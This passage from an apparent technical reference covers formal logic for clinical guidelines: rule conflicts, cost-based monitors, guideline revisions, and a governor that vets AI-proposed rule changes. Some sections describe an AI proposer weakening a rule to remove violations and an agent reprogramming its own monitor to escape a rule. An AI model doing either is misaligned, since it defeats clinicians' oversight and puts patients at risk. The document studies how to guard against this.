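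Prompts add paperwork. A language-model agent could also produce a plausible reason every time, so someone has to read a sample of the reasons. The grade of a recommendation shouldn't alone decide how urgently the software responds, because a strong recommendation may concern a routine check and a weak one may concern a dangerous drug.

### Whether formulas hide judgement

Critics can object that formal rules make clinical judgement look like measurement. A dashboard that reports 76% compliance doesn't show that a committee chose the starting event, and the exact figure may imply more precision than the guideline ever had.

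A hospital that avoids formulas still has to make this judgement. Rhee and colleagues' reviewers had to settle time zero case by case, and nobody who saw only the 11% and 24% pass rates could have worked out why they differed. Once a hospital has written its choice as a formula, a clinician can read it, object to it and rerun the same records with a different starting event. This works only if the hospital also publishes how it grounds each proposition, because the word "antibiotic" in a formula doesn't specify which drug codes count.

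### When two guidelines meet in one patient

Panels usually write a guideline for one disease, and the rules can clash in a patient who has two. SGLT2 inhibitors are diabetes drugs that doctors also use to protect the heart and kidneys. Suppose one guideline recommends them for chronic kidney disease and another forbids them for patients with symptoms of low blood pressure:

- G(kidney_disease → F sglt2)
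- G(low_pressure → G ¬sglt2)

Both formulas can be true together, because a patient with neither condition satisfies them vacuously. Software that only tests whether the rules can hold together will therefore miss the conflict. To detect it, the software must also assume that the patient has both conditions at the start, in which case no course of care satisfies both formulas.

Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, searched for conflicting recommendations in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, extracted the drug recommendations, matched their terms to standard medical codes and rewrote each recommendation as a condition and an action. For pairs of these rules, the Z3 solver then checked whether one patient could meet both conditions, and the software compared the actions.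 Xie and Du classified the conflicts by how the conditions overlap.

| Conditions | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 37 | continue the SGLT2 inhibitor on dialysis; stop it on dialysis |
| One includes the other | 115 | metformin contraindicated at a kidney function below 30; "avoid" below 45 |
| Partial overlap ("local conflict") | 2,442 | the kidney disease and low blood pressure rules above |

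By these counts, local conflicts make up 94% of the total, though the abstract gives 90.6%. Either figure probably overstates how often doctors face a real dilemma. Most clinicians would read the warning about low blood pressure as an exception to the kidney recommendation. Counting pairs also inflates the total, since 40 recommendations and 60 contraindications for the same drug can produce 2,400 conflicts. The metformin rules are compatible in practice, because a doctor who prescribes no metformin below 45 obeys both. The dialysis rules do contradict each other, and the 37 pairs of that type deserve a panel's attention first.

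Xie and Du corrected the translated rules by hand before counting. An expert had found 80.1% of 565 rules exactly right. In 63 of the 111 faulty rules, the model had lost context, for example by omitting type 2 diabetes when only the section heading mentioned it. Such a rule applies to too many patients and can create false conflicts.

They also tested the uncorrected pipeline on 226 pairs of rules. It found 90% of the conflicts, with an F1 score of 0.861. GPT-5, the best of four language models that judged the pairs without a solver, found 19% and scored 0.298. The comparison favours the pipeline because the researchers built the test from the pipeline's output after experts had corrected it, so the test was unlikely to include conflicts that the pipeline had missed entirely. Newer language models would probably do better than GPT-5.

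The rules contain no timing, which can remove a conflict or create one. Calcium tablets block the absorption of thyroid hormone, so a patient who needs both seems to face contradictory instructions. Taking them at least four hours apart resolves the conflict:

G(thyroid_hormone → ¬(O[0,4h] calcium ∨ F[0,4h] calcium)).

In the stroke example from the discussion of guards, the scan and the kidney test conflict only if the laboratory is slow, so a check that does not model time would not detect the conflict.

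### Monitoring rules that cannot all hold

When a conflict is unavoidable, a verdict of "violated" doesn't help much, because every option would receive it. *Monitoring Hybrid Process Specifications with Conflict Management* (Alman, Maggi and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that continues to compare the options. In its example, a patient has a peptic ulcer and a blood clot in a vein. The ulcer guideline calls for amoxicillin if a test for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* is positive. The clot guideline allows warfarin (an anticoagulant), a clot-dissolving drug or a mechanical intervention. A separate rule forbids combining amoxicillin with warfarin because this raises the risk of bleeding.

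If the test is positive and the physicians choose warfarin, they can skip the amoxicillin, depart from the clot guideline by using another anticoagulant, or accept the interaction between the two drugs. Alman and colleagues consider accepting the interaction the worst option and changing the anticoagulant the least bad.

The monitor turns each guideline and rule into an automaton and runs them side by side. An ordinary monitor could merge all the violated states into one, but this monitor keeps them apart, so it can track which rules have failed. Each guideline or rule has a violation cost. For a combined state q, cur(q) is the total cost of everything that would count as violated if the trace ended there. The lowest cost still achievable is

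best(q) = min(cur(q), best(q′) for every possible next state q′).

The software first sets best equal to cur in every state, then repeats the calculation until no value changes. It recommends a next event after which the lowest cost is still achievable.

Suppose the costs are 2 for the clot guideline, 5 for the ulcer guideline and 10 for the interaction rule. If the test is positive and the physicians have chosen warfarin, the lowest achievable cost is 2, so the monitor recommends amoxicillin with a different anticoagulant. Before they chose warfarin, the lowest cost could have been 0 if one of the other two clot treatments suited the patient. An early warning is therefore more useful than a good recommendation after the choice.

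Alman and colleagues report no experiment, and the method has several weaknesses for clinical use. Costs add up, so six breaches at a cost of 2 would outweigh the dangerous interaction. A strict ranking of the rules would prevent that. Each guideline has a single cost, so once a patient has missed the amoxicillin, dropping the rest of the ulcer guideline adds nothing to the total. Splitting guidelines into smaller rules would help but would multiply the number of combined states. The costs are also the same for every patient, although the danger of bleeding varies. The output would be safer as a list of options for a clinician than as an instruction to an agent.

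### Rules that give way

Clinicians expect a contraindication to override a recommendation. Logicians call a rule defeasible if another rule can override it in this way. LTL has no such mechanism. Adding a formula to a specification can only forbid more traces, and never releases anyone from an existing duty. The author has to rewrite the original rule instead:

G((kidney_disease ∧ ¬low_pressure) → F sglt2).

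Each further contraindication requires another edit, perhaps to dozens of rules. In a defeasible logic, the author leaves the recommendation unchanged, adds the contraindication as a separate rule and states which has priority. For a given patient, the software collects the rules that apply and discards any that a higher-priority rule opposes. If two opposing rules remain and neither has priority, the software draws no conclusion, and a clinician has to decide.

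A common default is to follow the more specific rule. This helps when one condition includes the other, but not with Xie and Du's 2,442 local conflicts, where neither condition is more specific. Giving every contraindication priority would resolve many of these conflicts but would sometimes be wrong, as with the urgent contrast scan for a suspected aortic tear.

Exceptions can also arise while a duty is still open. If the patient's blood pressure falls after the diagnosis but before they start the drug, the duty might end or only pause, and the guideline may not specify which. The formula G(diagnosed → F(sglt2 ∨ low_pressure)) ends the duty permanently. Reviving it requires another rule that starts when the pressure recovers.

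### Duties that follow a breach

Some duties arise only because someone has broken another rule. Philosophers call them contrary-to-duty obligations. A patient with a penicillin allergy must not receive penicillin, but if somebody gives it anyway, staff must watch for a reaction:

- G ¬penicillin
- G(penicillin → F[0,15min] observed)

In temporal logic, the first formula implies the second, because a trace without penicillin satisfies the second vacuously. Their conjunction is therefore equivalent to the ban alone. Once penicillin is given, the conjunction is violated whether or not a nurse watches the patient closely, so the specification no longer separates good care from bad when the patient is in danger.

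Keeping only the second formula would be worse. Under that formula, penicillin followed by observation is as acceptable as avoiding penicillin, so an agent could prescribe the drug without breaking any rule.

The two formulas therefore need separate verdicts. Alman and colleagues' monitor supports this by letting the violation of one rule trigger another. In their example, if someone breaks the ban on combining amoxicillin and warfarin, the warfarin must at least come after the amoxicillin. If the penalty is 10 for breaking the ban and 3 for breaking the order rule, giving the drugs in the safer order incurs a penalty of 10 and giving them in the other order incurs 13, so the monitor can still rank the safer order as better. For the patient with the allergy, a ward display could show the ban as violated and the observation as still due, with the minutes remaining.

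## Guidelines that change

### How long recommendations last

When a panel revises a guideline, a hospital that has settled all of its unclear terms and conflicts has to redo some of that work. The classic estimate of how soon guidelines go out of date comes from a 2001 review by Shekelle and colleagues of 17 guidelines from a US government agency. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports their estimate that at least one in ten was out of date after 3.6 years and about half after 5.8 years. Shekelle and colleagues advised panels to reassess every guideline after three years.

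Individual recommendations can go out of date well before the guideline as a whole. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* cites data showing that about 20% of recommendations were out of date within three years, and adds that guideline developers struggle to keep to their planned review dates.

Developers of a living guideline monitor the evidence continuously and revise individual recommendations as needed, without a fixed review date. NICE managed its COVID-19 guidelines this way. Staff searched for new evidence every week, checked ongoing trials every month, and revised a recommendation as soon as possible after a trigger such as a relevant study, a drug safety warning or a change in policy.

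McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, followed 1,182 of these recommendations between March 2020 and August 2022. The median time before NICE changed or withdrew one was 739 days overall and 335 days for drug recommendations. An earlier analysis of ordinary NICE guidelines found a median lifespan of 60 months.

At the overall rate McFarlane and colleagues report, a hospital with formulas for 100 such recommendations would have to change or retire one about every six and a half days, though in practice the changes would come in batches. COVID-19 is an extreme case, and more than half of the recommendations were about organising services during the pandemic. Even so, updating a specification by hand every few years would not keep up with a living guideline.

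NICE published its changes an average of 29 days after the decision to update. The hospital then needs time to rewrite and test the formula, so its checker may apply a rule for a month or more after the panel decides to replace it.

*Project objectives*, from the follow-up to the Protocure project, argues that living guidelines need a modular structure so that a panel can change one part without revising the whole document. Specifications are also easier to update if each recommendation has its own formula.

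### One rule through its editions

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign has kept a one-hour limit for antibiotics through several editions, but which patients it applies to has changed. The 2016 edition called for intravenous antibiotics within an hour of recognising either sepsis or septic shock, according to *Management of sepsis and septic shock in the emergency department*.

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines 2021* (2021) introduced the split described at the start of this reference, with one hour for possible shock or likely sepsis and three hours for possible sepsis without shock, counted from when sepsis was "first recognized". The 2026 edition applies the one-hour limit to septic shock and to probable or definite sepsis, and counts the three hours from when sepsis was "first suspected".

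Without the exceptions for earlier treatment, refusal and death, the formulas are:

| Edition | One-hour rule | Three-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | G(sepsis_recognised → F[0,1h] iv_antibiotic) | none |
| 2021 | G((possible_shock ∨ likely_sepsis) → F[0,1h] antibiotic) | G(possible_sepsis_recognised → F[0,3h](antibiotic ∨ concern_over)) |
| 2026 | G((possible_shock ∨ probable_sepsis) → F[0,1h] antibiotic) | G(possible_sepsis_suspected → F[0,3h](antibiotic ∨ concern_over)) |

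Each trigger is an event, true only at the entry where the condition first appears. "Possible_shock" and "probable_sepsis" include the more certain levels. The three-hour rule covers only patients without shock, and "concern_over" means clinicians no longer suspect an infection.

Suppose a nurse records a suspicion of sepsis at 10:00. At 10:40 a physician agrees that sepsis is possible, without shock, and the patient gets an intravenous antibiotic at 13:20.

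| Edition | Clock starts | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10:40 | 11:40 | violated |
| 2021 | 10:40 | 13:40 | satisfied |
| 2026 | 10:00 | 13:00 | violated |

These verdicts depend on how the hospital reads each edition. The 2016 edition had no separate category for possible sepsis, so the hospital might decide that its recommendation did not yet apply to this patient. The 2026 panel regarded its antibiotic timing as unchanged apart from wording. If the hospital uses the same entry for "first recognized" and "first suspected", the last two editions give the same verdict.

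According to *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, the main change, made in 2021, reflected several studies in which early antibiotics reduced deaths mainly among patients with septic shock. The panel lowered its rating of the evidence from moderate to low for shock and very low for sepsis without shock. The panel kept the strong recommendation for shock because these patients are at high risk of dying and tend to do worse when treatment is late.

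An agent that gave antibiotics to everyone at once would satisfy every formula in the table. The 2021 and 2026 editions also suggest holding back antibiotics when infection is unlikely and the patient is not in shock, which needs a formula of its own, such as

G((infection_unlikely ∧ ¬shock) → ¬antibiotic_started).

A hospital that updated only the deadlines would miss this part of the revision.

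### What a revision breaks

Between 2021 and 2026, the antibiotic formulas kept the same structure and time limits, and only the meaning of their propositions changed, which is easy to overlook. *The early antibiotic therapy in septic patients* describes how the 2012 edition set its one-hour limit for septic shock and "severe sepsis". In 2016 the Sepsis-3 consensus replaced the older criteria. *Timing of antibiotic initiation in sepsis and neutropenic fever* explains that severe sepsis was a stage between sepsis and septic shock in those criteria. If a formula still depends on a "severe sepsis" code after clinicians have stopped using it, the rule never triggers and every patient passes.

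Changing a proposition can also affect other rules that use it. The 2026 panel suggests an initial mean arterial pressure target of 60 to 65 mmHg for patients in septic shock who are 65 or older. The worked antibiotic rule treats a pressure below 65 as hypotension. If someone changes that shared threshold to 60 to match the new target, the antibiotic rule will miss shock in a patient whose pressure has fallen to 62. An author should therefore list every formula that depends on a definition before changing it.

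A proof about the old rule carries over to a new edition if the model is still accurate and every trace that satisfies the old rule also satisfies the new one. For example, a proof that patients get an antibiotic within one hour of recognition also covers a three-hour limit from the same moment. It does not cover a three-hour limit from first suspicion, because clinicians could suspect sepsis for several hours before recognising it.

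Agents can be out of date too. In 2021 the recommended initial pressure target for patients on vasopressors was 65 mmHg, with no separate range for older patients. Suppose a hospital coded this as MAP ≥ 65, where MAP is mean arterial pressure, and codes the new range for older patients as MAP ≥ 60 ∧ MAP ≤ 65. Two dosing policies treat a 70-year-old in septic shock:

| Pressure the policy maintains | Robustness, 2021 rule | Robustness, 2026 rule |
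|---|---|---|
| 68 mmHg | +3 | −3 |
| 62 mmHg | −3 | +2 |

The policy that maintains a value of 68 passes the obsolete 2021 formula, while the one that maintains 62 fails because it follows the 2026 recommendation. A hospital still using the 2021 formula would choose the wrong policy by current guidance, although the 2026 recommendation is weak and departing from it may be justified.

A language-model agent may have learned the old edition from years of articles that repeat it, even if its instructions quote the new one. Of the 129 statements in the 2026 guideline, 46 are new and 44 are carried over. The other 39 revisit earlier advice, but only three change its substance. An agent that knew only the 2021 text would therefore do well on most questions that both editions cover, and its errors on the rest could easily go unnoticed in an overall test score. The hospital should test it separately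 on cases where the editions disagree.

### Which edition governs a patient already in treatment

The 2026 edition appeared online on 23 March, according to HealthDay's *Guidelines Released for Management of Sepsis in Adults, Children* (2026). Each hospital has to decide when to adopt a new edition, and some patients will be partway through treatment when it switches.

Suppose that at midnight a hospital shortens its time limit for giving antibiotics from three hours to one. A patient whose time limit started at 22:30 gets the drug at 00:15. This is on time under the old rule, which set a deadline of 01:30. Under the new rule, the deadline would have been 23:30, before the rule took effect, so staff could not have been expected to meet it.

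Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, sets out a rule for such cases: an obligation keeps the version under which it arose. If version j takes effect at event nⱼ, an obligation that arises at event k belongs to the version for which

nⱼ ≤ k < nⱼ₊₁.

The guideline version in force when an obligation arises supplies the trigger, the required response and the deadline, even if a newer version takes effect before the deadline. Lanotte calls this origin-version semantics and proves that later revisions cannot change the outcome of an earlier obligation. The proof follows almost immediately from the definition, as the paper acknowledges, but it removes ambiguity about which version applies.

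The alternative is to apply whichever version is active when the checker evaluates the response. Lanotte gives a counterexample. The old rule requires event v exactly one time unit after event u, and the new rule requires w instead. In the trace, u happens at time 0 and v at time 1, but w does not happen. The origin version gives "satisfied", but the alternative gives "violated" if the new rule takes effect at time 1. Two hospitals with identical records could then get opposite verdicts because one updated its software sooner.

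The origin-version rule is harder to defend when a panel revises a recommendation because it was harming patients. Suppose a guideline requires a drug within 24 hours of diagnosis, and at noon the panel withdraws the recommendation because a trial has found that the drug increases deaths. For a patient diagnosed at 09:00 that day, the obligation under the old version is still open. If staff withhold the drug, the monitor will report a violation the next morning. Worse, a guard that steers an agent towards open obligations, as MENTOR does, would push it to give a drug that the panel now considers harmful.

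The hospital can avoid this by using the origin version to judge what people and agents did before the change, and the current version to decide what they should do next. A dose given at 11:00 would count as correct under the guidance in force at the time, while a guard would block one proposed at 13:00. The open obligation should end with its own verdict, such as "cancelled by revision", because it was neither met nor missed.

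An author can also allow for this in the original formula by writing F[0,24h](drug ∨ withdrawn), as with the earlier exceptions for death and refusal. This is compatible with Lanotte's rule because the release is part of the version under which the obligation arose.

For long treatments, how the formula is written can determine when a revision takes effect. The formula G(start → G[1d,14d] dose), evaluated once a day, creates a single two-week obligation, so a patient who has started treatment stays under the old edition until the course ends. If each morning of the course instead triggers a separate obligation to give that day's dose, the new edition applies from the next morning. Both versions can describe the same schedule, so authors should choose between them with future revisions in mind.

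### When an AI system proposes the revision

Most of Lanotte's paper is about letting an AI system propose changes to a rule. A ward's staffing, patients or sensors may change so much that an old rule is constantly violated. A learning system could adjust the rule, but the easiest way to eliminate violations is to weaken it.

The rules in this scheme require a response within a time window with at least a given probability. Before use, a designer divides the trigger and the response into protected and adaptable parts:

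- trigger = protected trigger ∨ adaptable trigger
- response = protected response ∧ adaptable response

The "or" prevents revisions from excluding a protected case, and the "and" prevents them from removing the protected response. The designer also fixes the permitted range of time windows and success thresholds.

The AI system only makes proposals, and a separate program called the governor decides whether to use them:

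1. When the success rate under the current rule drops, the AI system proposes revisions based on the events so far.
2. The governor rejects any revision that alters a protected part, changes both adaptable parts at once or goes outside the permitted range.
3. It selects one remaining candidate and monitors it alongside the current rule, which stays in force.
4. It activates the candidate only if fresh evidence shows a high enough success rate, both overall and on protected cases.

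The evidence has to be fresh because the AI system chose its proposal to fit the earlier events. For each group, the governor calculates a lower bound on the success rate:

L = p̂ − √(ln(π²q² / 6δ) / 2q),

where p̂ is the observed success rate, q is the number of completed cases and δ is the permitted probability of error. The q² allows the governor to recheck the evidence after every case without exceeding that error probability. Each later revision gets a smaller share of the total error allowance, so the limit holds over the system's whole lifetime.

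Lanotte tested the scheme on 30,000 simulated alarms for low blood oxygen, about 10% of them critical. The current rule allowed 1 to 3 time units for a documented intervention in response, and the AI system proposed changing this to 1 to 8. The required success rate was 0.9. The governor rejected a second proposal, which would have removed the intervention from the rule.

With the wider window, the success rate was 0.953 overall but only 0.608 for critical alarms. Checking only the overall rate would have activated the revision after 3,321 alarms, but the joint check never activated it.

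The overall rate is misleading because critical alarms are rare. If they make up 5% of alarms, staff could miss every critical alarm and still reach 95% overall. Lanotte simulated this case 200 times. The overall check accepted the revision every time, and the joint check never did.

The alarm study shows how the failure happens but not how common it is, because the success rates were set in advance rather than taken from patient data. The AI proposer was a small statistical model that was never given the success rate on critical alarms, so it could suggest a dangerous change without being malicious.

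With a threshold of 0.9 and an error allowance of 1.25% for the protected group, the governor needs 928 critical cases for the joint check, even if staff respond correctly to all of them. If 1% of alarms are critical, that takes about 92,800 alarms. A ward with 100 alarms a day would need more than two and a half years to reach that number, longer than the median NICE COVID-19 recommendation lasted. In a simulation with a true success rate of 95% on critical cases, the median requirement rose to 4,177 critical cases.

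An exact statistical test could reduce the wait. In another simulation, with a true success rate of 98%, it needed a median of 240 cases, compared with 1,461 for the governor's formula. However, the exact test assumes that cases are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is doubtful on a ward where staff and patients change. The designer could also define "critical" more broadly to collect cases faster, but Lanotte advises against choosing the protected group for this reason.

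A successful check covers only the cases the governor counted, and it applies to later alarms only if conditions stay the same. The scheme also allows just one candidate for each active version, so a candidate that never passes prevents further revision.

### Evidence of practice and evidence of benefit

A revision could pass both checks and still be bad for patients. If staff had intervened within eight time units for 98% of critical alarms, the governor would eventually have accepted the slower limit whether or not the delay harmed anyone, because the test measures what staff do and when they do it. Lanotte acknowledges that a monitor alone cannot distinguish violations caused by changed conditions from those caused by a real decline in safety.

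*Implementing a Collaborative Sepsis Protocol on the Time to Antibiotics* describes the adoption of the sepsis campaign's guidelines as "slow, incomplete, and delayed". A system that fitted the sepsis rule's one-hour deadline to common practice might have lengthened it.

Outcome data supported keeping the deadline. *Management of sepsis and septic shock in the emergency department* cites a study of 35,000 patients in which each hour of delay multiplied the odds of dying in hospital by 1.09. If the effect is causal and builds up steadily, two extra hours would multiply the odds by about 1.19. Relaxing the limit from one hour to three for everyone would then improve the compliance figures but lead to more deaths.

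The 2021 panel relaxed the limit for some patients based on studies of which patients benefit from early treatment. An automatic system could have reached a similar formula by counting late doses, with no evidence that the change was safe.

Evidence of benefit can also be weak, and panels can disagree about it. In 2016, *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* supported giving antibiotics within one hour, based on unanimous expert opinion. The 2024 edition suggests starting them as soon as possible but advises against a one-hour target. Its panel pooled 11 observational studies and estimated 22 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with treatment within an hour, with a 95% confidence interval from 57 fewer to 16 more. The studies did not measure the harms of hurried treatment, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

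Frequent violations should still prompt a clinical review, with outcome data where possible, before anyone changes the rule. Clinicians may sometimes adopt better practice before the written rule includes it, as the Dutch breast cancer audit suggested, but a count of violations cannot distinguish those cases from ordinary lapses.

Lanotte's scheme seems better suited to settings that a guideline leaves to the hospital, such as when to send a reminder. For clinical deadlines, the designer can cap the permitted range at the panel's limit, so the AI system cannot propose a longer deadline.

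### Keeping a specification up to date

Every formula, proposition and code list needs a version label, a source and the date the hospital starts using it. Each verdict should record the versions it relied on so that an auditor can later tell which rule the agent broke. The source must be more specific than "Surviving Sepsis Campaign", because the campaign publishes both guidelines and treatment bundles, which are short sets of steps based on those guidelines. According to *Sepsis*, a review of how bacteria injure patients, the bundles are updated after the guidelines, so the two can differ for a while.

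The hospital should update the agent and its specification together. If an agent looks up guidelines online, it may follow a new edition months before the hospital adopts it, and the checker will then report differences between the editions as violations.

The software that compares two independent translations of a sentence can also compare two editions of a rule, by searching for two kinds of trace:

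- old ∧ ¬new: care that was acceptable but no longer is
- ¬old ∧ new: care that was unacceptable but now is

If searches find behavior that the new rule allows and the old rule forbids, but none that the old rule allows and the new rule forbids, the new rule is weaker. A proof that an agent satisfies the old rule then also applies to the new one, as long as the model used in the proof is still accurate.

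The software must first replace each proposition with its definition in terms of record entries. Otherwise it would treat "hypotension" as the same proposition in both editions even if the threshold had changed, and could miss the difference. The trace of the patient treated at 13:20 satisfies old ∧ ¬new for the 2021 and 2026 three-hour rules. A clinician who sees that trace can decide whether the hospital wants an earlier starting time.

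Such traces should join the hospital's regression tests, a stored set of cases with verdicts that clinicians have agreed on. Software reruns all the cases after every update. If the new edition of the guideline doesn't explain a changed verdict, the update has probably introduced a mistake. Clinicians also need to review the stored verdicts when a guideline changes, because an outdated verdict will make a correct update look wrong.

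Local adaptations complicate this work. A Japanese hospital that starts from the international sepsis rule must account for its national panel's advice against a one-hour target. It may need to set a longer limit of its own, clearly labelled as local. Removing the limit altogether would leave G(sepsis_recognised → F antibiotic), whose violations no monitor can detect while the patient is still in hospital, and negating the formula would require staff to withhold antibiotics for an hour. Keeping local changes separate from the original rule lets staff review and reapply them when either panel publishes a new edition.

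Replacing a formula is simple when the monitor is ordinary software, but harder when it is built into a device such as an infusion pump. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring chip that accepts new formulas after installation. Its circuit is made of identical units that can each perform a basic logical operation and keep recent results in a queue. A compiler turns an MTL formula into settings for the units and their connections, so loading a new rule changes only the settings.

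In simulations, a version for formulas with up to 16 propositions and 16 operators took up 0.55 mm² and ran at 1.25 GHz, far faster than any clinical deadline requires. Its maximum time limit of 256 steps matters more. With one step per minute, the chip could check a three-hour rule but not a 48-hour one, which would need steps of about 12 minutes.

If obligations are still open when a new formula is loaded, a device following the origin-version rule would have to run the old formula alongside the new one until those obligations ended, so it would need enough capacity for both. The device should accept updates only from authorised staff, because an agent that could reprogram its own monitor could remove any rule it was about to break.
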